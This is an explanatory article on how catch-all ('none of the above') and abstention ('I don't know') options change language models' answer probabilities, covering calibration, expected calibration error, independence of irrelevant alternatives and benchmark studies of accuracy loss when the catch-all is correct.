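# How "none of the above" and "I don't know" options distort language model confidence estimates

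## What are catch-all and abstention options, and how is a model's confidence read?

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each answer on the list, and researchers and programmers commonly take the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. That number depends on what else is on the list. Many lists end with "none of the above" or "I don't know", and the two endings do different things to the probabilities. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in three formats:

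| | Forced choice | With "none of the above" | With "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| B | Melbourne | Melbourne | Melbourne |
| C | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| D | Perth | Perth | Perth |
| E | | None of the above | I don't know |

The four cities are the substantive options, and a format that allows only these is a forced choice. "None of the above" is a catch-all option, which is true when every substantive option is false. "Something else" and "other" are also catch-all options. "I don't know" is an abstention option. Choosing it means declining to answer, so it is neither true nor false of Australia's capital.

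Choosing a catch-all means claiming that every listed answer is wrong, while abstaining involves no claim about the list. If Canberra is removed from the options for Australia's capital, a person who knows the capital should choose "none of the above" with complete certainty and has no use for "I don't know". A person who has no idea what the capital is can honestly choose "I don't know" whichever cities are listed, but would be guessing if they chose "none of the above".

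The wording of an option does not always show whether it is substantive, a catch-all or an abstention. PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical studies, has the answers yes, no and maybe. "Maybe" counts as a substantive option, even though it sounds like abstention, because experts have labeled some of the studies that way, so it can be right or wrong. Li, He and Li (2026) renamed it "inconclusive" in *Beyond Calibration*. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) describes how its model returns "not found" when an invoice does not show the amount due. That answer is a catch-all, though it also sounds like abstention, because it is a claim about the invoice that anyone with the invoice can check.

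### How the option gets into the question

Adding "none of the above" leaves Canberra, the correct answer, on the list, so the new option E is always false. A model could ignore E on every question of such a test without losing points. For this reason, *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), a method for making existing tests harder, replaces one of the listed answers with "none of the above" instead of adding it as an extra option.

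The effect of replacing an option depends on which one is removed. If "none of the above" replaces Perth, Canberra is still right and the model has one fewer wrong city to reject. If it replaces Canberra, none of the remaining cities is correct, so the catch-all becomes the right answer and the question becomes a no-valid-option item. Elhady and colleagues chose the option to remove at random, so a four-option question lost its right answer about one time in four. In an earlier experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues always replaced the last option, whether it was right or wrong (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022).

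Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" works only if the other answers are false. Some questions ask for the best answer, and when that is removed, the second best may become a fair reply, which makes "none of the above" wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions and left them unchanged. They estimated that these questions make up about 20% of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier judged the replacement sensible for "the vast majority" of MMLU questions and did not filter them. If the 20% estimate is right, a fair number of the questions they altered had a doubtful answer key.

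An abstention option doesn't complicate the answer key in this way, because it is never the true answer, but someone has to decide how to score it.

Finally, the instructions can permit abstention ("you may decline to answer") without adding a letter E for it to the list. The permission may change what the model writes, but a program that reads only the probabilities of A to D will still get four numbers that sum to 1, with no indication that the model would have declined.

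Examiners and survey designers used these options long before language models existed. In an exam, "none of the above" keeps students from settling for the answer that looks most familiar, because they must also consider whether it is correct. Its value in exams is disputed. Elhady and colleagues cite research in which the option lowered students' confidence and led them to avoid it when it was the right choice. In a survey, "don't know" is for people who have no opinion and would otherwise make one up.

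### Five ways to read confidence

The most direct way to read a model's confidence is from the probabilities of the answer letters. Before a model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it scores every token it could write. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the scores for A to D are 1, 0, 3 and 0. The exponentials are about 2.7, 1, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 24.8. C (Canberra) gets 20.1/24.8, or 0.81, which is the model's confidence, and A (Sydney) gets 0.11. Any probability that goes to an added option E has to come from the other four, and how much should go there depends on what kind of option it is.

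A real model also assigns some probability to tokens that are not option letters. Researchers usually discard this probability and rescale the rest to sum to 1, a step called renormalization. The discarded share is often tiny. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median share on valid labels before renormalization was 0.997 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-E4B, both open models. Letter labels are useful because a model can phrase one answer in several ways ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), and without a single label the answer's probability would be split among them.

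A second way is to ask the model, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" This works even when the model's internal probabilities can't be accessed. But the model generates its answer as text, so the stated number may not match those probabilities. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations, whose probabilities should sum to 1. The two summed to 0.74 on average when read from the first token of the reply, but to 1.05 when read from the numbers the model stated.

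Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and count how often it gives the same answer. If it answers "Canberra" in eight of ten tries, its confidence in that answer is 0.8. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten calls and measures consistency, which is not quite the same as the chance of being right. Kadavath and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example suggested by the researcher Owain Evans, in which the model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked integers at random would be right about three times in four but would almost never repeat an answer, so this method would give it a confidence far below its accuracy.

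The fourth reading takes one answer at a time. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, say Canberra, and the model judges whether that answer is true or false. The probability on "true" is the confidence, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They used it both on answers from existing tests and on answers the model had just produced, and the second use was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, most of the model's own answers got a value near 50%. Repeating the question for each city gives the yes/no-per-option format. The four probabilities need not sum to 1, whereas in a list Canberra's probability is always relative to the other options. If all four are low, the result amounts to "none of the above", even though the prompt didn't offer that option.

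The fifth reading comes from a kind of model that is only a few months old.

### Decision models

A decision model returns probabilities instead of text. The first was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model", after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking, but the programmer Willison (2026) preferred "decision model" in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*. A program sends Jev a text or a data record, along with questions whose possible answers are fixed in advance. An answer can be yes or no, one of up to 255 options, or a position on a scale of described levels.

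Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the typical example of a customer's complaint about a failed payout. Jev gave "billing" 0.97 when asked which of four teams should handle the complaint, and gave "yes" 0.07 when asked whether the customer wanted a refund.

Other companies followed within weeks. OpenAI released its Decisions API, built with the model GPT-6 Luna, in early October. *Release* (Willison, 2026) found that it supported the same three types of question. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported on Microsoft's entry that month. Liquid AI released new versions of its own models in November.

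TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an answer that is not on the list. It can still give a high probability to a wrong answer on the list, and if the list has neither the right answer nor a catch-all, every answer it can choose is wrong.

There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Alongside the option probabilities, Jev returns a value that it labels "confidence", and this is not the probability of the top answer. Deußer and colleagues give the formula from Jev's documentation as (*Kp* − 1)/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of options and *p* the highest probability. The value runs from 0, when all options are equal, to 1, when a single option has everything. Now let the top answer have a probability of 0.40 on a list of four. The value is 0.20. Add a fifth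 option that receives no probability whatever, and the value rises to 0.25, although the model's view of the four answers has not moved at all. Anyone who compares lists with and without an added option should therefore use the probabilities. (In what follows, "confidence" means the probability of the selected answer unless the text names another reading.)

### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of a thousand answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, about 800 should be correct. TypeSafe trains Jev toward this goal, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

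The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, with each band weighted by the number of answers in it. Here is an invented model that has answered 100 questions:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
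| High | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09. Over all 100 questions, the average confidence is 0.76 and the accuracy is 0.75. These averages alone would make the model look almost perfectly calibrated, because its overconfidence in two bands and underconfidence in the third nearly cancel. Errors can also cancel within a band, so the choice of bands affects the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bands with equal numbers of answers, while Deußer and colleagues used fifteen bands of equal width, so their ECE figures are not directly comparable.

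A catch-all can be scored in this calculation because it is right or wrong like any other answer. An abstention is neither, so if a model picks "I don't know" with a probability of 0.7, there is no accuracy to compare with the 0.7. The evaluator can leave such replies out, count them as errors, or drop the option and renormalize the remaining probabilities. Suppose that the model in the table switches to "I don't know" on its 20 low-confidence questions and the evaluator leaves those out. The ECE over the remaining 80 is 0.06, a third lower than before, even though the model's answers and confidence on those 80 questions have not changed.

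### When software acts on the number

These details matter largely because programs increasingly act on confidence figures. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an executive at the document-storage company Box, who described a system that classifies business documents, routes them to the next step and sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers.

The right cutoff depends on the costs of errors and review. If a misrouted document costs $20 to fix and a review costs $2, the program should act alone when its expected loss, 20 × (1 − *p*), is below 2, where *p* is the probability that its answer is right. That happens when *p* is above 0.9. At a confidence of 0.94, the program acts alone, with an expected loss of $1.20. But if answers at that confidence are right only 80% of the time, the actual expected loss is $4, twice the cost of a review.

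Confidence that is too low is also a problem. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on prompt injections, texts that try to hijack a model's instructions. Jev scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text about 98% of the time. But at a cutoff of 0.5 it caught only half of the attacks, because it gave the rest lower probabilities.

Some documents belong to none of the listed types. Under forced choice, the probabilities for such a document still sum to 1, and if one type resembles it much more than the others do, that type's probability can easily exceed 0.9. The program then files the document without sending it to a reviewer.

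## What should happen to the probabilities when an option is added?

Adding "none of these" to the end of a list of document types might lower the probability of one type from 0.94 to 0.85. That is below the cutoff of 0.9, so the program sends the document to a reviewer. This change is an improvement. Whether a change counts as a distortion depends on how the probabilities should respond to the added option, which differs between catch-all options and abstention options.

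### Catch-all options

Suppose a question lists four answers. Given everything the model has learned, A has a 0.5 chance of being right, B has 0.2, and C and D have 0.1 each. The remaining 0.1, which we call *m*, is the probability that the right answer is not on the list.

Under forced choice, the model has nowhere to put *m*, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. The best it can do is report how likely each answer is if one of the four is right. This is a conditional probability, and the formula for it is P(*i*)/(1 − *m*), where P(*i*) is the probability of answer *i*. For A, that gives 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. A catch-all gives *m* a place on the list, so every substantive option should shrink by the same factor, 1 − *m*:

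| | A | B | C | D | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.111 | |
| With a catch-all | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The drop from 0.556 to 0.5 is a correction, since A's chance of being right was already 0.5 before the option was added. The ratios between the substantive options stay the same, so A is 2.5 times as likely as B in both rows.

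The gap between the two formats widens if the test's author deletes A from the list. The probability that the answer is unlisted is now 0.6. With a catch-all option, B should still get 0.2. Under forced choice, B gets 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so a model with reasonable underlying probabilities still gives even odds to an unlikely answer.

The right value of *m* depends on both the subject and how the author made the list of options. If "none of the above" is always false, *m* is 0 for anyone who knows this. In the four-option questions that Elhady and colleagues altered, "none of the above" was right about one time in four. A model with no information about the subject should have given it 0.25 on each question, and a model that could identify every correct answer should have given it 1 when it was right and 0 otherwise. Both would average about 0.25 over the whole test, so a correct average does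 not show that a model gave "none of the above" a high probability on the questions where it was right.

### Abstention options

"I don't know" cannot take over *m* in this way, because *m* is the probability of a fact about the list and abstaining is an act. Whether abstaining is sensible depends on its payoff as well as on what one believes.

Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Answering then scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0 when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), so the model should answer only above that threshold. An examiner can set the threshold to *t* by making the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is 0, and a guess can never score worse than an abstention.

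In the example, A has a probability of 0.5. The model should answer if a mistake costs a third of a point and abstain if it costs 3 points. Its beliefs about the four answers are identical in the two cases, but the ideal probability of "I don't know" goes from 0 to 1. No calculation from the beliefs alone could have produced either number. (The *p* in the rule is 0.5 and not the forced-choice figure of 0.556, because an unlisted answer also makes A wrong. At any threshold between the two, a model that went by its forced-choice confidence would answer when it should abstain.)

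Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work on reject rules. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt so that the model can use them to decide whether to answer. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), mostly uses an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. Subtracting *t* from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* converts them back to 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0. If abstaining earns 0.75, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

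Without a stated rule, the model has to use its own confidence threshold for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so two models that assign the same probabilities could both follow it and abstain at very different rates.

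Exams often use a milder penalty of 1/(*N* − 1) for a list of *N* answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring rules for language models, includes it as "negative marking". The break-even point is 1/*N*. On a four-option question, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so a blind guess, which is right a quarter of the time, gains nothing on average.

This rule removes the reward for random guessing, but it rarely makes abstaining the better choice. If the right answer is certain to be on the list, the *N* probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*N*. Giving the most likely answer is therefore better than abstaining unless all the options seem equally likely. A model that never abstains under negative marking may be overconfident, or it may be following the best strategy for that rule.

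When the payoffs are known, a model's choice can still reveal something about its beliefs. Under confidence-based marking, which *Check The Scoreboard* also covers, the model chooses one of three levels for its answer. Level 1 earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Level 2 earns 2 or loses 2, and level 3 earns 3 or loses 6. If *p* is the model's probability that its answer is right, the average earnings are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6, so level 2 becomes the best choice once *p* passes 2/3 and level 3 once it passes 0.8. A rational model that chooses level 2 therefore has a *p* between 2/3 and 0.8, whereas a rational "I don't know" shows only that *p* is below the threshold for answering.

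If a program samples the model's reply, a probability of 0.4 on "I don't know" means the model would decline 40% of the time. An ideal decision-maker would always answer or always decline a given question, unless the two options had exactly equal expected value, so the 0.4 reflects both the model's uncertainty and its readiness to decline.

This affects how an evaluator should treat the remaining probabilities. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" 0.4 and A 0.3. If "I don't know" took probability from all the answers in equal proportion, renormalizing raises A to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and this figure, rather than 0.3, should be compared with A's forced-choice confidence and not mistaken for the effect of abstaining on A's chance of being right. With a catch-all such as "none of the above", however, the unrenormalized figure is A's chance of being right, and renormalizing would discard the model's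 estimate of *m*.

### Willingness to abstain and the ability to tell known from unknown

A model can decline many questions without being good at picking out the ones it would get wrong. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly under forced choice. When "I don't know" is added, the first declines 10 questions, 9 of which it would have got wrong, while the second declines 50 at random.

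| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 59 | 31 | 66% | −0.34 |
| Second model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | −0.30 |
| First model, made to decline 50 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 92% | +0.34 |

The second model makes fewer mistakes and has the better score, although it has no idea which questions it can answer. It is merely more willing to abstain. (With a penalty this large, a model that declined everything would score 0 and beat them both.)

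The last row makes the comparison fair. The evaluator withdraws the first model's 50 least confident answers so that both models answer the same number of questions, which makes the first model's advantage clear. Moon uses this method, called matched coverage, to compare a model's own abstentions with abstentions based on a confidence score. If the model declines 40 questions, Moon compares them with the 40 questions that have the lowest confidence scores and counts how many right answers are lost in each case.

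One can also measure the ability to tell known from unknown without a threshold, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Jev's record on prompt injections shows good ranking with a badly placed cutoff.

A model's abstention rate can change without changing which questions it is most likely to decline. Suppose a change in the prompt adds the same amount to the score of "I don't know" on every question. The log-odds of abstaining rise by that amount for each question, so the model declines more often, but the order of the questions from most to least likely to be declined stays the same. A wording that doubles the abstention rate may therefore not make the model any better at recognizing which questions it can answer.

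There is a further check that does not require knowing the model's beliefs. As Moon argues, if those beliefs do not depend on the threshold, a model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 cannot consistently answer it at 0.9. The share of questions it answers can only fall or stay level as the threshold rises. Passing this check does not prove that the model follows the rule, since one that declines everything also passes. (Whether real models follow stated thresholds is a matter for later.)

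### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The standard so far has kept the ratios among the substantive answers fixed when either kind of option is added. Choice theorists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If A is 2.5 times as likely as B on a short list, it should still be 2.5 times as likely on a longer one.

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an equivalent condition in the 1950s, now known as Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an answer from a long list should equal the probability that the choice falls within a shorter list containing that answer, multiplied by the probability of choosing the answer when only the shorter list is available. In the example with the catch-all, the choice falls within A to D with a probability of 0.9, and A has a probability of 0.556 when only those four are available. The product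 is 0.5, which matches A's probability in the full list. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) explains how the axiom relates to conditional probability.

When every probability is above zero, a chooser who obeys the axiom behaves as if each option had a fixed strength and its probability were its share of the total strength. Softmax has the same form, with *e* to the power of the score as the strength. A system that scored each option separately and then applied softmax would therefore obey IIA. But a language model reads the whole list before it scores any option, so adding option E can change the scores of A and B.

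Luce's axiom gives implausible probabilities when two options are nearly the same. The economist Gérard Debreu illustrated this in 1960 with a choice of records, which Kohli and Jedidi (2015) work through in detail in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. Someone is indifferent between a Debussy suite and a Beethoven symphony, so each has a probability of 1/2. The shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. Under Luce's axiom, all three records now have equal strength and a probability of 1/3 each, so adding the second Beethoven recording lowers the chance of buying Debussy. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a similar example with words. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" cuts the probability of "dog" from 1/2 to 1/3, which they say "makes no sense".

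*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a theory of choice that avoids this result. It treats each option as a set of weighted features, called aspects. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left. In the record shop, the important aspects are "Beethoven" and "Debussy", with equal weights, and each Beethoven recording also has some minor aspect of its own, such as its orchestra. If the minor aspects have almost no weight, the first pick is "Debussy" about half the time, which eliminates both Beethoven recordings. Otherwise it is almost always "Beethoven", and the orchestra then determines which recording is chosen. Debussy keeps a probability of about 1/2, and each Beethoven recording gets about 1/4. When no two options share an aspect, the procedure gives the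 same probabilities as Luce's rule.

The difference is easy to test with a model. Let Canberra have 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and add "Sydney, New South Wales":

| | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney, New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Luce | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a test of this kind on Jev and expressed the predictions in log-odds. When a second Sydney is added, Luce's axiom predicts no change in the log-odds of Canberra against the original Sydney, and a fall of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, against the two Sydneys together. Elimination by aspects predicts a rise of 0.69 nats against the original and no change against the pair.

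Elimination by aspects gives the right answer here for a model's confidence. The two Sydney options are true in exactly the same circumstances, so adding the second gives no reason to doubt Canberra. The conditional-probability argument for IIA holds only if at most one option can be right, which is not the case when one option paraphrases another. It is sensible to add up the probabilities of paraphrases before comparing options, because splitting them can change the selected answer. If Sydney had 0.55 and split it evenly with its paraphrase, Canberra would be selected with 0.45. A list that offers both "none of the above" and "something else" splits the probability of the catch-all in the same way.

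It is also rational to violate IIA when the new option carries information about the old ones, even if the new option is known to be wrong. Suppose a history question offers 1845 and 1912, and a student considers them equally likely. The examiner then adds 1913, which the student knows is wrong. Examiners tend to put decoys close to the correct answer. If this examiner would add 1913 with probability 0.3 when the answer is 1912, but only 0.1 when it is 1845, the student should now consider 1912 three times as likely as 1845.

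A change in the ratios is therefore evidence of distortion only if the added option neither paraphrases an existing option nor gives a clue to the answer. An experimenter can come close to meeting this condition by adding an option from an unrelated subject, such as a news topic in a list of bank customers' requests. Rajput and colleagues included options like these, and even those changed Jev's odds.

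### Measuring distortion

The log-odds shift compares two answers, usually the right one and its strongest rival. It is ln(P(A)/P(B)) with the added option minus the same quantity without it. Under IIA the shift is 0. For a choice between two answers, a shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.76 or 0.63, depending on its direction. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in a plain average, so Rajput and colleagues also report the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared shift. Jev rounds to the nearest 0.01 and often returns exactly 0, which has no logarithm, so they add 0.005 to both probabilities before calculating the shift.

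Total variation distance summarizes the change across all the original answers in one number. To compute it, we drop the added option, renormalize the remaining probabilities, sum their absolute differences from the forced-choice probabilities, and halve the sum. The result is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives little weight to changes in very unlikely answers, while log-odds are sensitive to them. If an answer falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its own term adds 0.0045 to the total variation distance, but its log-odds against an answer whose probability stays the same drop by 2.3 nats.

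Here are two ways in which a model could get the earlier example wrong:

| | A | B | C | D | None of the above | Log-odds shift, A against B | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong ratios | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.18 |
| Wrong share for the catch-all | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

Neither measure detects the error in the last row. The catch-all has nearly four times the probability it should have, but the excess comes evenly from the other answers. An evaluator can find this kind of error only by comparing the catch-all's probability with how often it is the right answer.

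Some models also return slightly different probabilities when sent the same request twice. A measured shift is then almost never exactly 0, even if the added option has no effect, and squaring the shift or taking its absolute value turns this noise into apparent distortion. Rajput and colleagues correct for this by running every list twice. They square the shift, then subtract half the sum of the squared difference between the two runs with the option and the squared difference between the two runs without it.

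The subtraction works because a shift contains noise from two runs, one with the option and one without. If the noise is independent from run to run, it adds the variances of both runs to the average squared shift. The squared difference between two runs of the same list averages twice that list's noise variance, so half the sum of the two lists' averages is the amount to remove. Suppose the squared shift averages 0.09 over many questions, and the squared difference between repeats averages 0.04 both with and without the option. Subtracting 0.04 leaves 0.05, so the typical systematic shift is 0.22 nats, compared with 0.30 before the correction.

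## How much probability does "none of the above" receive?

Ideally, "none of the above" would get a probability that matches how often it is right. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, which only require a model to compare a few concrete answers. Adding "none of the above" also requires the model to judge whether any of those answers is true.

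When "none of the above" replaced option D in MMLU, accuracy fell sharply and the probabilities for D became much less reliable. The new option was correct about a quarter of the time if MMLU spreads its right answers evenly over the four letters, but even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely. Putting five or twenty worked examples in the prompt did not correct this. Yet the same model could often tell that an answer was wrong when it judged one proposed answer at a time as true or false, and its probabilities on that task were well calibrated except when very high or very low.

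### Accuracy when the catch-all is right

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, repeated the experiment on 28 models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to reason step by step before giving a letter. Each question appeared in three forms: with its original options, with "none of the above" replacing a randomly chosen wrong answer, and with "none of the above" replacing the right answer.

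| Accuracy | Original list | Catch-all is wrong | Catch-all is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 80.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% |
| Average of 28 models | 73.8% | 67.4% | 35.0% |

When the catch-all was the correct answer, six of the models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. One of them, Claude 3 Haiku, had answered 80% of the original questions correctly, but it was clearly biased toward wrong answers over the catch-all.

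The models did not completely ignore the option, though. When the catch-all replaced a wrong answer, there was one fewer concrete wrong answer to choose, so a model that never considered the catch-all should have scored slightly higher than before. Instead, average accuracy fell by 6 points, which suggests that the models sometimes chose the catch-all when it was wrong. The ranking of the models hardly changed (its correlation with the original scores was 0.98).

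Tam and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy when the catch-all is right as a consistent 30–50%, regardless of model size, but their figures for individual models vary more. The losses range from 16 to 60 percentage points, with 20 of the 28 models between 30 and 50. As a share of original accuracy, they range from 28% for DeepSeek-V3 to 79% for Yi-1.5-6B. Whether size matters depends on the measure. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 36 points and the 72-billion-parameter model lost 40, but the smaller model lost 57% of its original accuracy and the larger one 43%. *None of the Others* (2025), which ran a similar test in English and Spanish, reports an even wider range of relative losses, from 10% to 92.5%.

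Students also do worse when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which average exam scores fell from 61% to 42%, a relative drop of about a third, compared with just over half for the average model.

The loss also varied widely by subject, from 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics to 66% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues give lower figures in their abstract, 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, but the order is the same. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer first and then find that it isn't among the options.

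The altered questions also separated strong models from weak ones better than the originals did. One measure of this is the share of the top 27% of models that answer a question correctly, minus the share for the bottom 27%. In science and mathematics subjects, this difference rose on average from 0.37 to 0.47 when the catch-all was the right answer.

### Were the altered questions fair?

Some of the loss could come from questions on which "none of the above" is not really the right answer. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but when that option is removed, "an embryo", the stage before, becomes tempting. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o find and exclude questions like this, and compared its labels with human labels on a sample of 200. They report 72.4% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of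 0.82.

These two figures cannot both be correct, because kappa can never exceed the observed agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its formula is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c*, which cannot be negative, is the agreement expected by chance. If two labelers would agree half the time by chance, an agreement of 72.4% gives a kappa of 0.45, which would be rather weak support for the filter.

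Bad labels still cannot account for most of the loss. Even if 27.6% of the altered questions had a faulty answer key and every model lost the point on all of them, average accuracy on the sound questions would be 35.0/0.724, or 48%. This is 25 points below the original average, so about two thirds of the loss would remain.

### The catch-all's own probability

Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, but Tam and colleagues also examined probabilities for one model, GPT-4o mini. Its confidence fell by an average of only 0.03 when the catch-all was the right answer. The change ranged from a rise of 0.01 in college mathematics to a fall of 0.06 in international law. Accuracy fell by 40 points, so the model seems to have become badly overconfident. The comparison is inexact because the model had to answer immediately in the confidence test, without the reasoning it used in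 the accuracy test.

A bigger limitation is that they recorded only the probability of the selected option. If a model selects Sydney with a probability of 0.90, the catch-all's probability could be 0.09 or almost zero. A program could treat 0.09 as a warning sign even when another option wins, but a value near zero would provide no signal.

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about videos, replacing the right answer to each question with "none of the above". The models gave this option a probability close to 0 on most questions, while giving a high probability to the wrong answer they selected. Their confidence was nearly the same as on the original questions. In two versions of Google's Gemma 3, it was close to 1.0 on the great majority of questions both before and after the change. Because "none of the above" was right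 on every altered question, a model that could answer the original questions should have given it nearly all the probability.

On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 69% of the original questions correctly but chose the catch-all on only 34% of the altered ones. For Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 67% and 17%. The most accurate model did not always choose the catch-all most often. On a second benchmark, EgoSchema, InternVL3 had the highest accuracy at 79% but chose the catch-all only 10% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 72% accurate and chose it 61% of the time.

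If a model can't pick the right answer when it is listed, there is little reason to expect it to choose the catch-all when that answer is removed. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the questions that each model had originally answered correctly with the rest. For Qwen3-VL, the odds of choosing the catch-all were 5.5 times as high on the questions it had answered correctly. Together with its overall rates, this means that it chose the catch-all on about 23% of those questions and 5% of the others. On roughly three out of four questions that it had originally answered correctly, it chose a wrong answer once the right one was removed.

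The position of the catch-all option explains little of this. When Wang and colleagues moved it to each of the four positions, Qwen3-VL chose it between 18% and 30% of the time. Showing Gemma 3 12B 16 frames of each video instead of 8 did not help either, as its rate of choosing the catch-all fell from 30.9% to 29.2%.

Eight of the eleven models did worse on Video-MME when the instructions permitted the reply "none of the above" but the list didn't include it as an option. With neither the option nor the permission, the models rejected all the listed answers at most 2.4% of the time.

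Asking for step-by-step reasoning about each option had the largest effect. It raised Qwen3-VL's rate from 17% to 48% and InternVL3.5's from 14% to 26%. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions by 2 to 3 points and made replies much longer, with Qwen3-VL's average growing from 8 tokens to more than 1,000. Wang and colleagues did not test lists in which the catch-all was wrong, so part of the gain may come from the models choosing it more often on any question.

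### Newer text models

More recent models seem to do better than the older ones Tam and colleagues tested. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 2,382 clinical questions. They replaced each right answer with "none of the above", in the same position, and had the models answer without written reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the models. Jev went from 77.6% to 65.6%, Qwen3.8-27B from 78.6% to 68.4% and Gemma 4 31B from 82.3% to 65.9%.

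These losses of 10 to 16 points are much smaller than the average loss of 39 points in the earlier study, even though the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. The two studies used different questions, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

Jev still failed fairly often to notice when an answer it knew was missing. On questions it had originally answered correctly, it chose the catch-all about 70% of the time after the change. Some of those original answers will have been lucky guesses, in which case Jev would not necessarily notice that the right answer was gone. It therefore probably failed on somewhat fewer than 30% of the questions it really knew.

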